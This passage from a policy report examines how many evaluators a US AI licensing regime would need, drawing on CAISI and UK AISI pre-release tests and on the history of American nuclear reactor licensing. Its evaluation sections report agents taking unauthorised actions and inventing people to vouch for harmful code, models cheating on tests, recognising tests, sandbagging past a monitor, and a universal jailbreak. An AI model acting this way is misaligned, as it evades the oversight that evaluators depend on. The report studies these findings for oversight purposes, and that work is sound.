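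Others hoped the move would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its independence had not brought it much influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before they went offline in June, but its findings apparently had little effect on what the administration did. Testers working alongside Kratsios and Cairncross would at least have a better chance of being heard.

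Both readings could be right, since the move might give the testers more influence in private but less freedom to speak publicly. By November there was more evidence for the pessimistic reading, as reports remained unpublished and the Associated Press still put the budget at $10 million. In a licensing system, whom the evaluators report to could matter as much as the size of their staff, because a White House that controls them could speed up one company's review or delay another's regardless of the queue.

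### The British and European bodies

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has several times as much money as CAISI. In July 2026 Transformer reported that it had almost six times CAISI's funding, and in November the Associated Press put its budget at about eight times CAISI's allocation. The two ratios differ mainly because of the American figure.

| Comparison | CAISI budget used | Ratio | British budget implied |
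|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July | About $15 million, including half the modernisation loan | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |
| Associated Press, November | $10 million, the appropriation alone | About 8 | About $80 million |

A British budget of $85 million would be 5.7 times the first American figure and 8.5 times the second, so it would fit both articles reasonably well. UK AISI has put its funding at about £66 million a year, or $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer's ratio is fairer for fiscal 2026 because CAISI had the loan to spend. Associated Press's ratio is probably closer for the following year, unless Congress increased the appropriation.

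IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This looks too high. US federal spending, at about $7 trillion a year, is roughly four times British public spending of about £1.3 trillion ($1.7 trillion), and four times UK AISI's funding is about $350 million. IFP may have counted only part of British spending. A country with a larger budget also doesn't have more frontier models to test, so the number of models is a better guide to how much money evaluators need.

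UK AISI also had more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. If CAISI had the 33 people that its fiscal 2026 budget could support, UK AISI had at least 100. UK AISI's leaders had close links to the rest of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

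The British institute has several times as many staff as CAISI, which shows that a government can recruit a large testing group without a licensing law. But the institute has no formal power to block or delay a model's release. It probably couldn't take on American licensing reviews, because Congress would be unlikely to let a foreign agency decide what American companies may release.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has strong powers but relatively few testers. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. Only one of the office's five units dealt with AI safety, and the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe and helps apply the AI Act's other rules, so far fewer than 140 people could examine a frontier model. However, the Act lets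 the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so it can add testers without waiting to fill permanent posts.

### Why evaluators are hard to hire

Pay is the most obvious problem. The $195,200 salary in IFP's costing was the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the overall federal limit at around $250,000 and says that private companies pay even middling AI specialists several times more. The institute is an advocacy group arguing for reform, but Kratsios likewise told Congress that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in industry.

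Agencies can pay some staff more than the ordinary pay scale allows. IFP suggests using existing federal categories for senior scientists, and H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the Vice President's salary. Fifteen would be about a third of the 44 staff that the bill's $20 million could support, but only 8% of the 185 in IFP's larger version. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that one too. The higher pay limit would still be far below what a leading AI company can offer in salary and shares.

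Ordinary federal hiring is also slow. Managers have to classify each post, advertise it and rank candidates under rules designed for a broad range of jobs. The bill would exempt the 15 experts from the usual laws on appointments as well as those on pay. The exemption on appointments might help as much as the extra money, because a researcher with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to wait several months for a government agency to complete its hiring process.

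Some evaluators also need a security clearance. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified information. IFP expects CAISI to develop some of these tests with agencies that already have the expertise. Background checks can take months, and the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, which excludes many foreign researchers who work in American AI companies. CAISI could have uncleared staff test general abilities and cleared staff do the rest, but having separate queues would make waits longer.

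Conflicts of interest are particularly awkward in AI because the people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that build them. Federal criminal law forbids officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, so an evaluator with OpenAI shares would have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of decisions about OpenAI. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials off cases involving a former employer for a year unless the agency gives permission. Since OpenAI and Anthropic build most of the models near the frontier, a recruit from either company could be kept off much of the work. Burns's removal suggests that a past job at an AI company can be a political problem even where the law allows it.

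Kratsios's answer to the pay problem is to recruit people for "tours of duty", short periods of public service before they return to industry. A researcher might accept a lower salary for two years but not for ten. The tours bring in people with recent knowledge of how companies train their models, but CAISI has to keep replacing them. With 33 posts and two-year tours, it would need 16 or 17 recruits a year to stay the same size. If each post stayed empty for six months between tours, a fifth of the posts would be vacant on average, leaving about 26 people at work.

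Short tours also make the other problems worse. A six-month wait for a clearance takes up a quarter of a two-year tour, and a one-year bar on working with a former employer's models takes up half. Evaluators who expect to return to industry may also go easy on the companies that might hire them next.

### What a budget can and cannot tell us about capacity

An agency's budget roughly limits how many staff it can employ. At IFP's cost figures, CAISI could not employ 100 evaluators on $10 million. Even with $100 million, it would need time to find, clear and train 220. Sudden hiring could even slow reviews for a while if experienced evaluators spent their time interviewing and teaching recruits.

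The budget alone isn't enough to work out the number of reviews, because two agencies with identical budgets might finish very different numbers. The total also depends on how many people a review needs and how long they spend on it, which the next section covers, and on what the agency has already built. IFP expects CAISI to need many engineers at first to write its tests. The tests can then run for years before they need major changes, so the same people could move to running them.

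Other organizations may also pay for much of an agency's capacity. The Energy Department has supercomputers and weapons specialists, and companies sometimes give testers free access to their models. Under the American AI Security Act, the reviews would go to the NSA, which has a far larger workforce than CAISI and keeps its detailed budget secret. CAISI's $10 million budget would then be a very poor guide to how long developers would wait.

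## How long government tests of frontier models take

The queueing examples assumed that a team of evaluators needs 46 days for each review, but real government tests have sometimes been much shorter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Outside testers of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week.

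These evaluators were working to Anthropic's launch date, so a week is how long Anthropic gave them, which may not be how long they needed. Nearly all the evidence on this subject has the same problem.

### The documented cases

CAISI's predecessor, US AISI, tested two models jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had "a limited period of access" before the release, and they tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The second, six weeks later, was OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the same three abilities but not the safeguards, probably because the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one.

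In both cases the institutes warned that ordinary users would probably get better performance from the model than the testers had, and that a longer test would support firmer conclusions.

The 2026 cases come mainly from UK AISI's own posts and from the system cards (safety documents) that OpenAI publishes with its models. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for cyber ability in the spring. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI's contribution on monitoring (whether an overseer could catch the model misbehaving) states that limited testing time reduced the depth of the analysis. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

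A dash in the table marks a missing value.

| Model and release | Government tester | Time allowed | Effort reported | Subjects | Left out or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited"; days missing | — | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Longer tests; more ways of setting up the model as an agent |
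| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited"; days missing | 400 attempts at the American cyber tasks | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Safeguards; the final version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | — | Alignment | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | UK AISI | — | — | Cyber | A newer, stronger version |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | UK AISI | — | 10 attempts at one simulated network; six hours attacking the safeguards | Cyber, safeguards | The final safeguards |
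| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | CAISI | — | — | Cyber, biology | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (monitoring tests), September 2026 | UK AISI | "Limited"; days missing | Four evaluations | Ability to evade monitoring | Tests of the model acting as an agent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None | None | Everything |

Every row lacks the start date and the number of staff, the two figures a budget committee would most want. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mentions engineers, scientists and subject specialists, so we know what skills the test needed but not how many people.

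By its own count, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If it did them all after the first joint test in October 2024, it averaged about 25 a year. This doesn't mean it could handle the 20 applications a year in the earlier example, because CAISI also tests Chinese models and models that are already public, and one "evaluation" could be anything from an automated benchmark to a month of expert probing. To calculate how long an evaluation takes on average using Little's law, we would also need the average number under way at once.

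The best available figure for how long a fuller test takes is a norm, not a measurement. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If evaluators would find a hidden danger once every 30 days on average, as assumed earlier, they would miss it 79% of the time in one week and 39% of the time in four.

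### One evaluation, step by step

Before testing starts, the developer and the agency have to agree on what the evaluators may see and how to protect it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both CAISI and UK AISI a version close to the one it planned to launch and a second version that refused fewer cyber requests. Without the second version, evaluators can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or just refuses to. Examining the model's internal workings would let evaluators reach reliable conclusions from fewer runs, but a leak would then do the developer more damage. Agreeing on access and safeguards takes calendar time, and much of the work falls on the developer's staff.

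Security problems can also stop a test. During cyber testing in 2026, UK AISI deliberately gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, and hiring more evaluators wouldn't have shortened that pause. On 1 October UK AISI described security changes it had made and others it still had to make.

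UK AISI tested o1 on 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately because public tasks and their solutions may have been in the model's training data. Only specialists can write good tasks, and they need to do most of this work before the model arrives. An agency can reuse the tasks on many models, though, so the average work per review falls until the tasks become too easy.

The evaluators then try to get the best performance they can from the model, a step called elicitation. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff tried it on a practice set of tasks, read the results, rewrote the prompts and added ways to recover from errors. They ran the full set, found more problems, went back to the practice set and then ran everything again. If they had stopped after the first run, some of o1's failures would have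 come from poor formatting rather than a lack of ability, and the model would have looked safer than it was. Elicitation needs engineers who are good at getting models to work.

Running the tests mostly takes computing power. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 cyber tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt, or 40,000 in total. UK AISI's later tests of GPT-5.5 were much larger. One simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. Evaluators with enough computing power can run the ten attempts at the same time, but the model has to finish each step of an attempt before starting the next, so extra computers don't shorten an individual attempt.

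GPT-5.5 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, which is a small sample for a licensing decision. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, evaluators who run ten attempts have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no success. To reduce that chance below 5%, they would need 29 attempts, and up to 2.9 billion tokens, for a single task.

Grading is quick when a computer can do it, as in cyber challenges where the model must find and submit a hidden piece of text. But a score doesn't measure how much a real attacker would gain. For o1, cyber specialists from US AISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were. If o1 had used all 40,000 messages, reading them at ten a minute would have taken one person about 67 hours, so the specialists presumably read a sample.

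Evaluators also have to check for cheating. For example, a model that is supposed to break into a computer might instead find the answer in a file that was left exposed. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can give a model a higher score than its abilities warrant, and evaluators may notice only if they look at how it reached the answer.

Public reports take longer than private ones. The institutes shared their first findings with the developers before both 2024 releases, but published the Sonnet report four weeks after the model came out and the o1 report 13 days after. A licensing agency could send its findings to the applicant just as early, but it would still need a careful written record before refusing a licence, because the company might challenge the refusal in court.

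The last step is to test again after the developer has fixed something, and in voluntary testing this step often isn't completed. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final set because the version it received had a configuration problem. After UK AISI described its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version that did better and was the first to complete both of UK AISI's simulated networks. A licence based on the first version would have relied on an underestimate of what the company had built.

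An agency short of computing power can buy more within days if it has the money. A shortage of skilled staff is harder to fix, because the same few specialists are often needed to write tasks, elicit a model's best performance and interpret strange transcripts.

### Why each generation costs more to test

UK AISI finds that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Evaluators therefore need ever longer tasks to find a model's limits. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take skilled people, ran into this problem in 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

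Specialists need more time to write longer tasks, models use more tokens to attempt them, and the agency may have to pay human experts to do them for comparison. If three experts each tried five month-long tasks (160 hours each), the comparison would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Evaluators can estimate the human time instead, as UK AISI did for its 20-hour network attack task, but an estimate is less reliable.

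Stronger safeguards also make testing take longer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours. A model that needed 40 times as long would occupy one expert for 240 hours, or six working weeks. Evaluators who give up after two weeks can't tell whether the safeguards are sound or more time would have broken them.

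Models also increasingly recognise that they're being tested. Apollo Research found clear signs of this in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. A model that knows it's being tested might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 almost never deliberately underperformed, but couldn't be sure how to interpret this because the model had so often guessed the purpose of the test.

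OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could hide an ability by telling it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment measures its ability to deceive, not its inclination to do so. But evaluators who rely on a low score need to rule out the ability as well.

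One response is to make tests more realistic, but this is hard because a capable agent can learn a lot from its surroundings. When UK AISI put an open-source agent inside a closed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite measures meant to prevent this. More realism also brings back the security problem, since an agent with a real internet connection could attack real systems.

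Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this too is getting harder. UK AISI found that Astra could solve much more difficult mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries the institute expected were missing. It did not finish testing whether Astra could evade a monitor while acting as an agent, so it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

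Some of this work will take less time as testers share tools and automate more of it. For now, though, testers would probably learn less about each new model from a fixed four-week test than they did about the last one.

### What a full review would add

An applicant would wait 49 days if a licensing agency gave its evaluators the four weeks in the European code, the developer then spent two weeks fixing a problem, and the evaluators spent another week checking the fix. That is close to the 46 days in the queueing examples, but partly by luck, because the two-week and one-week figures are guesses.

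The evaluators would be busy for only 35 of the 49 days. If they worked on another application while the developer made its fixes, a team could finish ten reviews a year instead of seven. An agency that based its estimate on all 49 days would therefore underestimate how many models it could review, but it would still need to tell applicants to expect a 49-day wait.

A licensing review might take much longer than 49 days. In a voluntary test, evaluators can report on cyber ability and leave biology for later, but a licensing agency would have to cover every danger listed in the law before approving a model. The agency might also want an independent assessment. Under the June executive order, the NSA director decides which models meet a threshold that the NSA helps to set. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors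 and acknowledges that they would add time and cost.

Some factors could also shorten a review. A law could require developers to hand over their own test results, training details and finished safeguards on the first day, whereas UK AISI often has to negotiate for them. Developers could send early versions during training, as Anthropic did with some previous models. A minor update might need only a week, and an obviously unsafe model could fail on the first day.

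I would not use the voluntary record to choose between these possibilities. The evaluators stopped when the company was ready to launch, so even complete data on start dates and staff numbers would mostly reflect companies' release schedules. The record is much better evidence of what evaluators leave out under pressure. In the published cases, they most often left out testing the final version and testing the model on long, realistic tasks.

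### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The delays of June and July 2026 were the closest American equivalent to licensing decisions on frontier models. The evidence suggests they were caused by something other than CAISI's small staff.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export the Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter therefore made Anthropic wait for government approval, which an ordinary pre-deployment test does not do by default.

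The dispute began after Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Lau and colleagues report that Amodei refused, arguing that a potential jailbreak that was narrow rather than universal didn't justify removing the models for everybody.

More evaluators might have helped settle how serious the jailbreak was, but there was no queue for the models to wait in. CAISI had apparently just tested the model, and its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

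The events that followed look mostly like bargaining. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed different demands. The department partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day.

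Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the controls were withdrawn because of his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that blocked the reported jailbreak. Building and checking it must have taken some of the 18 days, but the date it was ready is not public.

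A technical dispute started the delay, and political bargaining probably accounts for most of its length. A shortage of evaluators is the least likely of the three causes. It could still have mattered indirectly, if officials would have trusted a larger, more prominent CAISI to settle the dispute in the first few days.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6, but near the end of June it agreed to at the White House's request, after consultation with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The public release came on 9 July, so the delay for ordinary users was probably about two weeks or less.

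The immediate cause of GPT-5.6's delay was a political request that no law backed. Sam Altman told staff in a leaked memo that this wasn't OpenAI's preferred way to release a model, and that the company hoped to work out a more sustainable process with the government. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in delaying the model and then approving it. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI was waiting for a CAISI team to become free.

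The officials' reasons are harder to establish than in Anthropic's case, where the jailbreak was widely known. They may have wanted more time to test the model's cyber abilities, or they may have been reluctant to let OpenAI release a powerful model freely while Anthropic's were still restricted. Another agency, such as the NSA, could also have spent part of those two weeks testing the model, probably in secret. Outsiders can't rule that out without knowing what the White House asked for and when it received an answer.

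## Nuclear licensing and the halt in US reactor construction

American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, then ordered none for about three decades. Reactors required a government licence throughout. A shortage of reviewers slowed construction permits in the late 1960s, probably by several months each, but it explains very little of the later halt in orders. If it had caused the halt, it would be a serious warning for AI.

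### The order boom

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped that other utilities would then buy reactors, and they did. In its own history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses civilian reactors, counts four reactor sales in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

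A utility needed a permit to build a nuclear plant and a licence to run it. Both came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. The AEC didn't have enough qualified reviewers for the boom in applications. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had almost five times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to over 18 months.

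This is the clearest case of a reviewer shortage in the history of nuclear licensing, but the applications were also getting harder to review. Utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one much larger than 200. A bigger core gives off more heat after it shuts down, and in 1967 an AEC task force warned that melted fuel might breach the containment building if the emergency cooling failed. More staff would have shortened the queue but couldn't have answered questions that nobody had yet studied experimentally.

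In experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency coolant in a small model reactor escaped through a broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, but the result worried the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Utilities and members of Congress were pressing the agency to license faster, so it issued interim cooling rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. Critics attacked the rules, and the AEC held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half.

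### Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, partly because its own staff were "all but overwhelmed" and it feared long delays. On 23 July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that this was inadequate. The AEC accepted the ruling, which gave its reviewers a large new task. Utilities worried that plants close to completion would sit idle while they waited for the reviews.

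In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating reactors, and partly because President Nixon wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975.

Utilities began cancelling reactor orders in 1974, and they never completed any of the reactors they ordered between then and 1978. The NRC received no new applications for construction permits after 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, came too late to have caused the collapse in orders, though it may well have discouraged utilities from ordering again.

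After the accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licences and reassigned many of its reviewers to work on the accident and its lessons. It allowed fuel loading and low-power testing again in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August, about 17 months after the accident. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors.

Some reactors took extraordinarily long to license. The owners of Seabrook, in New Hampshire, applied for a construction permit in 1973 and did not receive an operating licence until 1990. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, had waited only from 1956 to 1960. Part of the delay at Seabrook came from Massachusetts, which refused to help plan an evacuation of its nearby beaches, and the NRC had to write a new rule to get round the refusal.

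The next wave of applications began in September 2007. Davis, an economist at Berkeley, counts 16 applications for 24 reactors during the following year. Natural gas was expensive, Congress had approved new subsidies, and many people expected a limit on carbon dioxide emissions. Then gas prices fell and companies dropped most of the projects. Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were the first in decades to go from a new order to completion, and began commercial service in 2023 and 2024. Two at V.C. Summer, in South Carolina, also received licences in 2012, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

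### The case against the regulator

The strongest argument that regulation caused the halt concerns rules that changed during construction, and has little to do with queues. The physicist Bernard Cohen made this argument in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), where he called the problem "regulatory turbulence". If the regulator decides that pipes need stronger supports before construction starts, an engineer changes a drawing. If the builder has already poured the concrete, engineers have to redesign that part of the plant, crews have to tear out finished work, and everybody else may have to wait, while interest keeps accumulating on the money already spent.

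Labour costs fit this account fairly well. *Costs of nuclear power plants* gives 1987 labour costs of about $1,520 per kilowatt of capacity at a typical nuclear plant, $660 at the best-run nuclear plants and $520 at coal plants. On-site supervision cost nearly five times as much at the typical nuclear plant as at the best ones. Crews would need more supervision if they kept stopping for redesigns.

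But the best-run plants had to satisfy the same regulator, so the rules alone can't explain the gap of more than two to one. Some of them may have been luckier with the timing of new rules, and others may have had better managers.

Devanney argues in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that the AEC's power to change rules after a contract was signed also ended fixed-price deals like Oyster Creek. Utilities then paid for overruns and could often pass the cost to customers, which gave builders less reason to economise. The NRC's history gives a simpler explanation, that General Electric and Westinghouse had priced the early contracts too low and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Both explanations could be true if new rules caused some of the losses.

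Critics also say the NRC's fees give it less reason to hurry. The agency bills applicants for its reviewers' time, at about $300 an hour in recent years, so an applicant pays more when a review takes longer. However, Congress sets the NRC's budget, and individual reviewers don't keep what they bill. The fees are also small compared with the cost of a plant. A 100,000-hour review would cost $30 million, or 0.3% of the cost of a $10 billion reactor.

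Preparing an application can cost much more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on its first application for design approval. Some of this went on engineering NuScale would have needed anyway, but a start-up has to raise the money years before it can sell anything. The NRC then reviewed the design from March 2017 to August 2020. The review was slow, at about 41 months, but the NRC had planned on 42.

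In November 2023, after the reactor had been approved, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first project to build it because the expected price of its electricity had risen sharply and too few customers had signed up.

### The case for other causes

Falling demand growth probably explains most of the cancellations in the 1970s. In the 1960s American electricity use grew about 7% a year, doubling roughly every decade, so a utility with ten gigawatts of capacity would plan to add another ten within a decade. After the 1973 oil shock growth fell to about 3%, and at that rate the same utility needed only 3.4 gigawatts more. It no longer needed about two-thirds of the plants it had planned, however quickly the government could license them.

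High interest rates in the 1970s and early 1980s made long projects much more expensive. If a builder spends an amount *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at rate *r*, the bill on completion is

*C* × (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

At 10% interest, financing adds 30% to the labour and material costs of a five-year project and 118% to those of a 14-year project. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts construction times at 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s and 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, so many utilities faced roughly this increase in financing costs.

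Poor management was also common. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described a Washington State reactor whose owners had stopped construction at 60% completion, after investing $2.1 billion, but noted that other American plants were producing reliable, cheap electricity. Utilities had also ordered many different designs, often customised, so builders and reviewers learned less from each plant than they would have from repeating one design many times.

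In a more recent example, the NRC took nearly four years to license Vogtle, and the owners took another 11 to 12 years to finish it. It cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and its main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. Waiting for the licence was not the main cause of the overrun, though regulation still played some part after 2012 because the builders needed NRC approval for certain design changes.

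### What the cost studies measured

In 2007 Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated the lifetime cost of electricity from 99 American reactors. For each reactor, they divided the total cost of construction, interest, fuel and operation by the electricity it produced. The results ranged from roughly 3 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 dollars. This is a good measure of what nuclear power cost the people who paid for it, but it can't distinguish costs caused by strict regulation from costs caused by bad contractors.

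Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, criticized earlier studies for covering only 26% of the world's reactors, mostly in the United States and France. They compared the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, meaning what each plant would have cost if built instantly, with no interest. American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some later plants. Costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in some, so Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

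Reason magazine's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* took this as evidence that regulations after Three Mile Island had driven up American costs. Nordhaus pointed out in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the accident, and the cost of those plants soared.

The comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of regulation, though. France had one state-owned utility that built the same designs repeatedly, and it didn't need to persuade dozens of private companies to order them. American projects were also going over budget before the 1979 accident. *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, reports from federal statistics that reactors cost almost three times their original estimates on average, and that the underestimates were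 as bad for reactors ordered in the early 1970s as for those ordered much earlier. But many of those plants were still unfinished at the time of the accident, so later rules could explain part of their overruns.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused the study of cherry-picking data and of including misleading figures from early demonstration reactors. Their most important complaint was that it used overnight costs, which exclude interest and so leave out much of the cost of long construction. If regulators caused the delays, a study of overnight costs also understates the harm they did. Costs in South Korea seem to have fallen steadily, but IFP notes that the figures come from the country's utility without an independent audit.

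In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs of building American reactors and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. In recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

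Their results suggest that management and working methods mattered a lot, but Cohen could reply that builders needed so many supervisors because of stricter inspection and changing rules. Cost accounts show what builders spent money on, but often not why they needed it. None of the four papers measured how long applications waited for an available reviewer.

### Telling a shortage of staff from a strict review

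A researcher can separate the two by comparing the hours that reviewers work on a file with the months the review takes. Suppose a reactor needs 50,000 hours of review, and 30 reviewers each work on it for 1,500 hours a year, so that their work takes about 13 months. If the review also stops for six months while the applicant answers questions and for three months while the commissioners decide, the applicant waits about 22 months.

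Doubling the staff from 30 reviewers would cut the total time only from 22 months to about 16, because extra reviewers can't make the applicant answer faster. Halving the staff would raise the total to about 36 months, but the agency would still bill for 50,000 hours. If the agency instead demanded twice as much analysis from the original 30 reviewers, the total would also be about 36 months, but the bill would double. The NRC's hourly fees, which applicants dislike, would therefore help in working out why a review was slow.

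The review of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming is unusually well documented. According to the NRC (2026), TerraPower applied in March 2024, the NRC accepted the application that May, and the commissioners authorised a construction permit on 4 March 2026. The agency had first scheduled 27 months for the review. By February 2025 its draft safety evaluation was a month ahead of schedule, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025) reported, and the NRC later aimed to finish the review by the end of 2025.

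The technical review took about 18 months. The final decision came 22 months after the review began and 24 months after TerraPower applied. These figures exclude the years the company spent discussing the design with the NRC before it applied.

The safety review came in 11% under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*. If the budget was a fair guide to hours, the NRC did about 89% of the planned work in about two-thirds of the planned time, or roughly a third more work per month than planned, so most of the time saved came from working faster and only a little from doing less. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* credits a complete application and quick answers to questions, along with the NRC's staff and support from Congress and the President. TerraPower has an interest in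 praising its own application, but missing information and slow answers do delay reviews.

| Project | What the NRC approved | Planned review | Actual review |
|---|---|---|---|
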